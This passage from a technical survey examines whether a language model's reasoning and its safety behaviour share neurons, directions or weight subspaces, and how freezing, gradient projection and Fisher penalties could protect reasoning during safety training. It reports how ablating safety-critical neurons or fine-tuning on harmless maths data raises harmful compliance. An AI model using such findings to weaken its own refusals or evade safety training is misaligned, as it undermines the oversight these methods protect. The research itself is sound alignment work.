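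A single-task model can show that verification may depend on particular heads, and it provides a simple setting for developing methods to find them. However, it cannot reliably indicate how many heads a developer would have to protect in a general model. That share rose from 0.5% of all heads in the CountDown model to 18% in the general one. Most mathematics problems also do not include a target number in the prompt to check against. Checking a step in a proof requires knowledge the model learned in training, and Lee and colleagues only speculate that similar subspaces are used for this.

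### Adding and subtracting a backtracking direction

Venhoff and colleagues looked for directions instead of components. They generated chains of thought for 500 tasks in ten categories with three distilled models, and GPT-4o labelled them. For each behaviour and each layer $\ell$, they computed a difference of means,

$$u_\ell=\bar a_\ell(\text{labelled passages})-\bar a_\ell(\text{all text}),$$

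where $\bar a_\ell$ is the average of the residual stream after that layer. The labelled passages include the token just before the behaviour begins, where the model may be "deciding" to change course. The researchers rescaled each vector to the length of the average activation.

To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding $u_\ell$ would change the model's next-token probabilities by multiplying $u_\ell$ by the gradient at that layer. This is the same linear approximation as the gradient-times-weight score, applied to activations. They chose the layer with the highest estimate, skipping early layers where the vectors mostly resembled the embeddings of particular tokens. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 17 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 29 of 48 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

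On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack in a larger share of their text, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing affected those behaviors the same way. Most pairs of vectors were nearly unrelated, but the uncertainty and backtracking vectors overlapped moderately.

This is good evidence that the models' activations contain usable controls for these behaviours. It is weaker evidence about reasoning ability, because Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each behaviour occurred, not whether the answers were right. They also used GPT-4o's labels to define the vectors, and they acknowledge that GPT-4o missed some behaviours and reported others that weren't there. The three models had all learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so the results may not hold for a model trained directly by reinforcement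 learning.

### A direction that the base model already has

In July 2025, Ward and colleagues reported that one such direction exists before any reasoning training. They ran chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B through both that model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They then computed a backtracking vector from each model's layer 10 activations, averaging over tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. These vectors steered better than ones taken at the moment of backtracking.

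The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of about 42 degrees. Two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles. The table summarises the results of adding each vector to each model.

| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | no backtracking | more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | no backtracking | more backtracking |

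The base model's vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector. It produced far more backtracking words than random noise, the average activation, or vectors for deduction and problem set-up, although noise also had some effect. The base model's vector did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it seems to represent something more abstract that later layers turn into backtracking.

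Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposes an existing representation. Their result also narrows down where the trained change lies, because layers 1 to 10 of the base model already produce the direction, but adding it at layer 10 has different effects in the base and reasoning models. The difference must come either from the weights after layer 10, which training changed to respond to the direction, or from other information that the trained lower layers supply alongside it. Replacing the reasoning model's first ten layers with the base model's and testing whether the vector still works would help distinguish these possibilities.

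The finding covers one pair of models and one part of the mechanism. The direction was present throughout the text, including many places without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. It worked only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Ward and colleagues therefore suspect that it is one of several signals the model combines.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) extends this idea with a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a classifier derived from the reasoning model determines when to add vectors for particular reasoning behaviours. If the hybrid reasons as well as the reasoning model, that would suggest that training mainly taught the timing, although the vectors may carry over more than timing because the researchers optimise them to predict the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models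 disagree. The hybrid can work only if some vector can induce these behaviours in a base model. Ward and colleagues' failure to induce them may therefore reflect the limits of simple difference-of-means vectors more than those of the base model.

### Do the features track reasoning or cue words?

Sparse autoencoders, which the study of arithmetic features used, offer another way to find such directions. Zhang and colleagues trained one on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to 500 maths problems, using one activation per reasoning step. They averaged the features specific to reflection into a single vector $w$ of unit length and removed it during generation:

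$$h'=h-w\,(w^\top h).$$

The model then reflected less, and strengthening the vector made it reflect more. In the published example, the amount of self-checking changed but the final answer stayed correct in both cases, so at least some reflection is unnecessary.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressed the three most active features at layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it was thinking. This consistently damaged the formatting of formulas and final answers. Suppressing one of the features made the model write longer, more repetitive text with less content and more phrases like "let me check". Anyone measuring reflection by counting such phrases would have mistaken this failure for more reflection. The researchers chose the features for their total activity, so the damage may also reflect the features' general role in writing.

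Researchers usually find "reasoning features" by comparing activations on reasoning text and ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this approach mainly because the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary. A feature that detects the word "wait" would pass the comparison. Adding that feature to the activations might even make the model write "wait" and then reconsider, because the model has learned what normally follows the word.

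A simplified calculation shows why sparse autoencoders might favour features that respond to cue words. Let an activation be $h=a v_1+b g$, where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue word and $g$ is the reasoning itself, spread randomly over many other directions. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a=b=1$, $\lambda/2=0.2$ and 100 directions for the reasoning, the cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The reasoning coordinates are typically about 0.1, so most become zero, and about 1% of the squared length of the reasoning part survives. Ma and colleagues present their version of this argument as motivation for experiments, since real reasoning may not be spread so evenly.

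They then tested features from six models, one of them a reasoning model, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from web text. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text and measured how much its activation rose. In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the features rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, and between 23% and 66% rose by at least 0.8, a large one. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 77 of 100 features responded at least weakly to words from a maths dataset and 59 to words from a general one. These shares are somewhat inflated in the criticism's favour, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting words and kept the strongest effect.

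Gemini 3 Pro then tried to refute 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. In up to ten rounds per feature, it guessed what the feature detected, wrote text without reasoning that should activate it, and reworded reasoning text in ways that should leave it inactive. None passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The standard was strict, because a feature had to stay inactive on every imitation and active on every paraphrase. Running the same procedure on features with a well-established meaning would show how often it rejects good ones.

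Ma and colleagues also strengthened three features in Gemma-3-12B. They describe the changes in accuracy as minimal, but in their results, strengthening one feature lowered GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, and strengthening another lowered it to 20.2%. These drops do not show that the features are reasoning features, since adding twice a feature's maximum activation could disrupt almost anything the model does.

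The criticism applies to single features, and as Ma and colleagues say, reasoning could still be spread over many. It applies less directly to the difference-of-means vectors, which involve no sparsity penalty. Ward and colleagues' vector came from tokens before the cue word and did not directly promote "wait", which partly answers the criticism. However, they measured its effect mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm". Under strong steering, the share of "wait" sentences that GPT-4o also labelled as backtracking fell from 63% to 48%, so part of the apparent effect may be extra cue words without backtracking.

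*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, so that no single word could dominate. It tested whether features still detected backtracking after the cue words were removed from reasoning text. The version that reconstructs a passage's average activation found 66% of the cases, compared with under 5% for two autoencoders that work token by token. This supports the complaint about token-level features and suggests that a better method can avoid the problem. However, the 66% does not account for false alarms, and detecting backtracking in text does not show that a model uses the feature to backtrack.

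### Counts before and after safety training

No published study seems to have counted backtracking or self-verification on reasoning problems before and after safety fine-tuning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) comes closest, but it measures how uncertain models are at words such as "wait" rather than how often they reflect. *SaRO* (2025) counts only reflections and self-corrections about safety policies, in chains of thought for 200 prompts.

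A suitable study would give the same maths problems to the model before and after safety training and have judges label the reasoning chains without knowing which model wrote them. It would need counts both per problem and per thousand tokens, because a model that writes half as much will usually backtrack fewer times per problem even if its rate per token is unchanged. Adding the backtracking vector to the safety-trained model would help to show whether it had lost the ability to backtrack or could still do so but no longer did.

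### From a direction to a choice of weights

To protect backtracking, a developer needs a list of weights or a constraint on their updates. Either can start from a direction $u$ of unit length. Neuron $j$ writes to $u$ with strength $u^\top W_{\text{down}}[:,j]$ per unit of activation, and its gate reads from $u$ with strength $W_{\text{gate}}[j,:]\,u$. Similar products work for attention heads. Lee and colleagues used a calculation of this kind in their search for the three verification heads, then confirmed the result by ablation.

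Ward and colleagues' result suggests that protecting the weights that read the direction matters more than protecting those that write it. The base model could already write the direction, so masking only the weights that write it would leave the response added by reasoning training unprotected. The layer where steering works best is also not necessarily the one to freeze. In the distilled Llama model, steering works best at layer 10, but the weights that respond to the direction are in later layers. Those layers may or may not include 15 and 18, whose removal did the most damage to mathematics in Nepal and colleagues' tests.

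Gradient projection is better suited than freezing to protecting a direction $u$ in the residual stream. It can require $\Delta u=0$ for every safety update $\Delta$ to a matrix that reads from the stream. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this blocks only one of 4,096 input dimensions, so it barely restricts safety training. But it doesn't preserve the other signals that trigger backtracking, and updates in earlier layers could still change how strongly $u$ appears.

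As with Dong and colleagues' neurons, steering does not show that the direction is necessary to the model, so a developer should test removing it before protecting it. Safety training may also need to change this mechanism, because a model that detects a harmful request partway through its chain of thought has to backtrack by abandoning its current approach.

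## Whether reasoning and safety use the same parameters

Freezing the weights a model uses for reasoning has little effect on safety training if the model can learn to refuse without changing them, but hinders it if refusal depends on the same weights. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether reasoning and refusal share weights, partly because they measure different kinds of overlap.

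### Three kinds of overlap

Two tasks overlap in neurons if the same neurons rank near the top for both. If each task's list of top-ranked neurons contains 5% of the model's neurons, two unrelated lists will share about 5% of their entries by chance.

The usual measure of how much two tasks overlap in direction is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between their activation vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. Moving the activations a distance $L$ along the reasoning direction also moves them $L\cos\theta$ along the safety direction.

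Researchers measure overlap in weight subspaces by training a model on each task, subtracting the starting weights, and comparing the directions that account for most of each change in the weights.

Reasoning and safety can use the same neurons but orthogonal directions in activation space. Take two neurons with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose later layers use $a_1+a_2$ to solve maths problems, and the model refuses a request when $a_1-a_2>1$. The reasoning direction is then $(1,1)$ and the safety direction is $(1,-1)$, which are orthogonal because their dot product is $1\cdot1+1\cdot(-1)=0$.

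| Change | $a_1$, $a_2$ | Sum (reasoning) | Difference (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Raise both by 1 | 4, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Raise $a_1$ and lower $a_2$ by 1 | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Switch off neuron 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Switch off neuron 2 | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 |

The two neurons matter equally to reasoning and refusal, so a score based on gradient size would rank them at the top for both. Switching off neuron 1 damages reasoning and stops the refusal. But safety training could raise $a_1$ and lower $a_2$ by the same amount, which would strengthen refusal and leave the sum unchanged. Freezing both neurons would block this harmless change.

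Reasoning and safety may also use different neurons that write to the same direction in the residual stream, in which case training either set of neurons affects both behaviours.

### Evidence for shared neurons

In 2024, Chen and colleagues gave an early neuron-level account of a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, though they didn't study reasoning. After finding safety neurons, they applied the same method to models trained on other kinds of preferences. About 15,000 neurons ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness. If each list held 20,000 neurons, as in their main experiments, chance would produce an overlap of only about 1,100 in Llama 2.

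The researchers then copied the activations of these shared neurons from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety. In all three model families, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful. They conclude that helpfulness and safety require different activation patterns from the same neurons.

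The same study weakly suggests that reasoning and safety use separate parameters. Neuron rankings from two reasoning-related preference datasets correlated much less with the safety rankings than the helpfulness rankings did. This is only indirect evidence about large reasoning models, because learning to prefer better solutions differs from learning to write long chains of thought.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Thinking Backfires* that reasoning and safety share neurons. They study what they call reasoning-induced misalignment, the reverse of the safety tax, in which strengthening a model's reasoning without any harmful material makes it comply with more harmful requests. They fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K and measured the share of harmful responses to HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. This share rose by about five percentage points on average, almost entirely because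 of four models. In a control experiment, the training questions kept the same stories but asked the model only to copy a fact from the text, and the average share hardly changed.

The researchers identified a set of safety-critical neurons and switched them off. As expected, the models complied with harmful requests more often. Their maths accuracy also fell by 18.2% on average, compared with 7.3% after switching off the same number of random neurons.

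This suggests that some neurons serve both abilities, but the damage may not be specific to reasoning. The researchers selected the neurons whose activations rose most when they reworded a harmful request so that the model would refuse it. This ranking may favour neurons whose activations vary widely, and removing those could harm almost any task more than removing random ones. A better test would compare them with random neurons that have a similar range of activations, and would also measure performance on a task other than maths.

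### Measuring entanglement during training

Yan and colleagues also proposed a measure of entanglement, the reciprocal activation shift (RAS). Let $a_{0,j}$ and $a_{1,j}$ be the activation of neuron $j$ before and after reasoning training, and let $n$ be the number of neurons. On harmful requests, the researchers measure how much activations shrink:

$$\delta^-_{\text{safe}}=\frac1n\sum_{j:\,a_{0,j}>a_{1,j}}\left|\frac{a_{0,j}-a_{1,j}}{a_{1,j}}\,a_{0,j}\right|.$$

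On maths problems, they measure how much activations grow:

$$\delta^+_{\text{math}}=\frac1n\sum_{j:\,a_{1,j}>a_{0,j}}\left|\frac{a_{1,j}-a_{0,j}}{a_{0,j}}\,a_{1,j}\right|.$$

RAS is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta^-_{\text{safe}}\,\delta^+_{\text{math}}}{\delta^-_{\text{safe}}+\delta^+_{\text{math}}}.$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both shifts are large. Shifts of 4 and 4 give a RAS of 4, while shifts of 7 and 1 give 1.75.

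RAS averages the two shifts separately, so it can be high even if no single neuron shows both. For example, activations could fall in half of the neurons on harmful requests and rise in the other half on maths. The measure is also very sensitive to activations close to zero. A fall from 1 to 0.5 contributes 1 to the first sum, but a fall from 1 to 0.01 contributes 99, so a few neurons can dominate the result.

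To test whether RAS tracks the loss of safety, the researchers saved eight checkpoints while training each of four models on GSM8K. They treat this loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases an older ability. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the change in the rate of harmful responses.

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
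|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Growth on maths alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests alone | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

RAS on safety-critical neurons has the highest average correlation, and the contrast with random neurons is large in Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. But in OLMo2-1B, random neurons did almost as well, and in both OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, growth on maths alone did better than RAS. Successive checkpoints from one run are not independent, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. Even if the eight checkpoints were independent, a correlation of 0.71 would only just reach the usual threshold for significance.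 The result is moderate evidence that activations in safety-critical neurons change as safety declines, and weaker evidence that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons.

The effect on safety also depends on the type of reasoning data. The researchers had a language model rewrite the training solutions to include shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess. All eight models gave more harmful responses after training on these solutions, and RAS was higher in each of the four models for which the researchers report it. After training on solutions of similar length without the shortcuts, five of the eight models gave fewer harmful responses. Learning to reason therefore does not always weaken safety, even if reasoning and safety share neurons.

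### A small angle between two directions

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) compares safety and reasoning directions, rather than neurons, in Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The safety direction is the average difference between activations on refusals and on compliant answers. The reasoning direction is the average difference between activations on correct solutions and on the model's own wrong solutions, across four sets of maths and science problems.

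Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated vectors look similar. The researchers corrected for this by whitening the activations, which rescales them to vary equally in every direction. The cosine between the two vectors was then negative from layer 10 onward in the 36-layer model and from layer 4 onward in the 28-layer model. Its average magnitude was about 0.13.

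That is an angle of about 97 degrees, close to a right angle. A step of length 1 along the reasoning direction also moves the activations 0.13 away from safety. Removing this part of the step would leave $\sqrt{1-0.13^2}\approx0.99$ of its length, so in these coordinates a model could move almost as far towards better reasoning without moving away from safety.

The cosine is small but probably not random noise, since two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. It could still reflect who wrote the solutions, which the reasoning direction may partly encode because the correct ones were reference answers and the wrong ones came from the model. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling both correct and incorrect solutions from the same model. The consistent sign across layers is only limited evidence, because neighbouring layers share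 most of their residual stream and so give similar measurements.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful HEx-PHI responses rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one. In the larger model, activations moved away from the safety direction in all five layers where the researchers expected the effect. In the smaller model, the movement changed sign from layer to layer and averaged almost zero. Prompts with a larger shift away from safety tended to have a larger increase in harmfulness, with rank correlations of 0.48 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger.

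Better reasoning may not have caused these shifts, because the fine-tuning barely improved reasoning. The larger model gained 2.4 points on GPQA and 0.4 on AIME 2024, and lost 2.9 on AIME 2025. Learning a new answer format, with a long thought before each answer, could have shifted the activations instead.

The researchers found stronger evidence that the two abilities are separable when they repeated the training with a penalty on squared movement along the safety direction. Harmful responses fell to 10.0% and 11.3%, and both these rates and the reasoning scores were close to those of the original models. GPQA scores were 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after training without the penalty, but with 448 questions these differences are hard to distinguish from noise.

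In the smaller model, applying the penalty to seven layers did not restore safety, because the movement continued in other layers. Extending the penalty to 14 layers did restore it. A developer who protects a reasoning direction in only a few layers could face the same problem.

The original effect, a loss of safety with reasoning preserved, did not appear in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B, two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, or the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on different maths data. In Ministral, reasoning declined substantially without any increase in harmful responses. Measuring the cosine in these models too would help show whether a negative value predicts a loss of safety.

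### Switching off reasoning heads

The main evidence that reasoning and safety use different parameters comes from Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They switched off attention heads that they considered critical for reasoning and checked whether the model still responded safely. They call these heads "neurons".

To choose the heads, Hu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each head's output to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Accuracy was near chance in the first 11 layers and reached just over 60% in later ones. They reasoned that the early layers prepare information for the later ones, so they selected the top 10% of heads in the first 11 layers. They then tested three chat models with and without those heads. All figures in the table are percentages.

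| Model | CommonsenseQA accuracy, before → after | Safe responses, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.4 → 23.8 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 48.7 → 33.4 | 99.6 → 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.3 → 32.8 | 97.0 → 98.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that current safety training is superficial because refusals don't depend on reasoning. Their results show at least that these models can lose much of their accuracy on one task and still respond safely to direct harmful requests.

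The selection of heads is less convincing. Each classifier had about 300 test examples, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If no early head carried information about correctness, the top tenth would still average about 55% accuracy by chance. The selected heads may therefore be close to a random sample of early heads, and the comparison includes no random heads to rule this out. Removing early heads can damage everything a model does, and CommonsenseQA was the only measure of reasoning.

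The safety scores are also not very sensitive to damage. The models started at 97–100%, so their tendency to refuse could have weakened considerably without changing any response. Another language model, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses and would probably rate an incoherent one as safe. Counting explicit refusals and testing requests whose harm is less obvious would make the result easier to interpret.

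### Do the results conflict?

The studies tested different models, components and tasks, so their results can all be correct.

| Study | Models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma | neuron rankings after preference training | safety overlaps with helpfulness, much less with reasoning |
| Yan and colleagues | general and reasoning models | switching off safety-critical neurons | maths declines more than with random neurons |
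| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B and 7B | angle between directions | nearly orthogonal, slightly opposed |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama chat models | switching off early attention heads | CommonsenseQA declines, safety hardly changes |

In the two ablation studies, Yan and colleagues removed safety components and measured maths, while Hu and colleagues removed reasoning components and measured safety. A component that serves both abilities can go undetected in one of these tests. In the two-neuron example, both behaviours use neuron 2, but switching it off lowers the reasoning sum from 4 to 3 and leaves the refusal in place.

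Convincing evidence that reasoning and safety are separate would need to show, in the same model, that removing one set of components harms reasoning but not safety and that removing another harms safety but not reasoning. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. The number of components whose removal harms both would indicate how much a mask could achieve. For this reason, some training methods sort units into safety, utility, complex (needed for both) and redundant groups.

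The two studies also point to different layers. Hu and colleagues removed heads only from the first 11. Zhu and colleagues measured how much more fine-tuning changed activations on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and the difference peaked at layers 15–19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 20–26 in the 3-billion-parameter model. If the middle or later layers also determine refusal in Llama models, removing early heads would be a poor test of whether reasoning and refusal share components.

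In Qwen2.5-7B, there is some evidence that reasoning and safety depend on different layers. Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 23 hurt mathematical performance most, and that layer lies outside the range where safety-specific changes peaked. In layers 21–27, fine-tuning changed activations more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. These findings compare removing a layer with fine-tuning it, so they give only a rough indication that a developer might protect layer 23 and leave the safety layers trainable.

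Another difference is what the classifiers detect. Hu and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and these remained nearly perfect after they removed the reasoning heads. But a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. In the fine-tuned Qwen models, Zhu and colleagues could still detect harmful prompts with 98% accuracy, while a classifier for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Hu and colleagues' classifiers therefore provide little evidence about refusal, and the argument that reasoning and safety use separate parameters has to rest on the models' responses.

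Whether reasoning and safety share parameters may depend most on the type of model. A chat model can refuse as soon as it detects a harmful request, while a reasoning model may reach its answer during the chain of thought. In Qwen3-4B with thinking switched off, Yan and colleagues could separate refusals from compliant answers by their activations before the answer began. With thinking on, the activations for the two overlapped during the chain of thought.

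Safety training can also make refusal depend more on reasoning. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on harmful requests paired with refusals, with or without an explanation of why the request was harmful. Across 20 ways of disguising harmful requests, attacks succeeded on average 26.0% of the time without the explanations and 7.6% with them, while MMLU scores were almost the same. If a model trained with explanations refuses by reasoning, a mask based on tests of ordinary chat models could block changes that this training needs to make.

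### No separate subspace for safety

Even if reasoning and safety share neurons, a developer could try to keep the weight changes for each in separate subspaces. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this approach could preserve safety during later training, using five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The later training was on maths word problems, so the results are also relevant to protecting reasoning.

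The researchers obtained a candidate safety subspace from the difference between the weights of a base model and those of its aligned or safety-tuned version. A singular value decomposition splits this difference into a ranked list of parts, each with one output direction and one input direction. The output directions of the top-ranked parts span the candidate subspace. If safety had its own subspace, training on harmful data should change the weights mostly within it, and training on maths should change them mostly outside it.

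For both maths and harmful training, the candidate subspace contained about the same share of the update as a random subspace of equal size. But when the researchers kept only the part of the maths update that lay along the top directions, GSM8K accuracy improved more than when they kept an equally large part along random directions. Doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful. Any change along the top directions therefore seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

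In another test, the researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Both harmfulness and maths accuracy fell. Removing the candidate directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random directions, but lowered maths accuracy more. Applying the method to individual layers did not separate the two effects either.

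The researchers also compared the updates directly. Let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the main output directions of two updates, numbering $k_1$ and $k_2$ and chosen to account for a fixed share of each update's squared size. Their overlap is

$$\mathrm{MSO}=\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The value is 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the expected value is $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$. With 200 and 400 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.10.

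All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. In the models that the researchers had safety-tuned themselves, the largest overlap was between the maths and safety updates, and it was much larger than the overlap between the safety and harmful updates. A developer who tried to protect reasoning by keeping safety training out of the main directions used by maths training would therefore probably remove much of the safety update too.

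However, the overlap measure considers only output directions. Suppose maths training changes a matrix by $u v_1^\top$ and safety training changes it by $u v_2^\top$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal. Both updates write to the same direction $u$, so the overlap is 1, the maximum. But the safety update adds $u(v_2^\top x)$ to the output for an input $x$, which is zero if $x$ lies along $v_1$. If maths problems produce only such inputs, safety training leaves the matrix's output on them unchanged. Niu and colleagues' method protects inputs in this way, so it could still work when the output directions overlap heavily.

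Protecting inputs works best if maths problems and harmful requests produce different activations. Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on maths problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts and again found more overlap than expected by chance. In some cases, a harmful set overlapped more with maths than with the other harmful set. Classifiers can still separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, since they need only one minor direction along which the two groups of activations differ, even if both groups vary along the same main directions.

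The success of low-rank safety updates suggests that that minor direction may also be enough for safety training. The size of the protected subspace would then matter a lot, because protecting every direction used for maths could block the one needed for refusal. A direct test would remove the part of a safety update that lies in maths subspaces of increasing size, and measure both refusal and reasoning at each step. Repeating this with random subspaces of the same sizes would show whether choosing the maths directions gives a better trade-off than simply making the safety update smaller.

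## What theory says about protecting parameters

Each method of protecting reasoning relies on a mathematical argument that certain weight changes leave reasoning intact. The arguments differ in what is preserved (weights, outputs or an average loss) and in how far training can go before they fail. None of them addresses benchmark accuracy directly. Most use a loss $\ell(\theta)$, such as the negative log-probability that the model gives to correct solutions, because it changes smoothly with the weights. Below, $\theta_0$ is again the weights before safety training, and $\delta$ is the change that training makes to them.

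### Freezing

Freezing a weight guarantees only that the weight keeps its value. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers,

$$y=w_2\,w_1\,x,$$

with $w_1=2$, $w_2=3$ and $x=1$, so that the output is 6. Suppose a developer freezes $w_2$ and safety training lowers $w_1$ to 1.5. The output falls to 4.5. The frozen weight still multiplies its input by 3, but that input has fallen from 2 to 1.5.

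Freezing can also prevent a repair. If $w_2$ were trainable, it could rise to 4 and bring the output back to 6. Training on refusals alone would not cause this change, but training that included some reasoning problems would.

Freezing from the bottom up gives a stronger guarantee. If the token embeddings and the first ten layers are frozen, those layers compute the same activations as before for any text, including text outside any calibration set. Freezing a single higher layer doesn't have this effect. To preserve exactly what layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B computes, a developer would also have to freeze every layer below it, which would leave only the last few of the model's 28 layers for learning refusals. Even then, changes to those last layers could make the answer worse.

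For a mask based on gradients, a weaker guarantee is available. A small change raises the reasoning loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of that loss, and freezing a weight removes its term from the sum. Suppose the frozen weights account for 90% of the squared length of $g$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the increase to

$$\sqrt{0.1}\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\approx 0.32\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

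compared with $\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert$ without the mask. So a mask that covers 90% of the squared gradient still allows about a third of the worst-case damage. Typical damage should be much smaller, because the worst case requires the safety update to point exactly along the rest of the gradient. But the comparison assumes updates of equal length, and with fewer weights available, training may have to move each of them further to teach the same refusals.

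### Fisher-weighted penalties

A penalty lets every weight move but discourages changes that are likely to harm reasoning. Its derivation starts from a local approximation of the reasoning loss:

$$\ell(\theta_0+\delta)\approx\ell(\theta_0)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If earlier training has brought the loss to a minimum, $g$ is zero and only the last term remains.

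$H$ is hard to compute, so researchers replace it with the Fisher information $F$. The replacement works because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the weights are. Differentiating that sum twice gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\log p\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top\big]=0,$$

with the average taken over the model's own answers. The second term is $F$, so $F$ equals the average second derivative of $-\log p$. It matches $H$ if the model's answers follow the same distribution as the correct solutions. Adding the result to the safety loss $\ell_s$ gives the training objective

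$$\ell_s(\theta_0+\delta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta\;\approx\;\ell_s(\theta_0+\delta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,\delta_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The version on the right keeps only the diagonal of $F$. This method, which dates from 2017, is elastic weight consolidation.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original derivation, which uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a set of weights given both datasets is proportional to the probability of the new data under those weights, times the probability of the weights given the old data. The method approximates the second factor with a bell curve centred on the old weights, whose width in each direction depends on $F$. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the same penalty.

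Near the starting point, the safety loss is roughly a straight line with gradient $g_s$. The objective is then lowest at

$$\delta_i=-\frac{g_{s,i}}{\lambda F_{ii}}.$$

A weight with four times the Fisher score therefore moves a quarter as far for the same safety gradient. A large enough gradient can still move any weight.

The two-weight network shows where the approximation goes wrong. Suppose that 6 is the correct output and that the loss is half the squared error. The output changes by 3 per unit of $w_1$ and by 2 per unit of $w_2$. If the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix is

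$$F=\begin{pmatrix}9&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table compares the true increase in loss with the estimates $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ and $\tfrac12\sum_i F_{ii}\delta_i^2$.

| Change in $w_1$, $w_2$ | Output | True increase | Full Fisher | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
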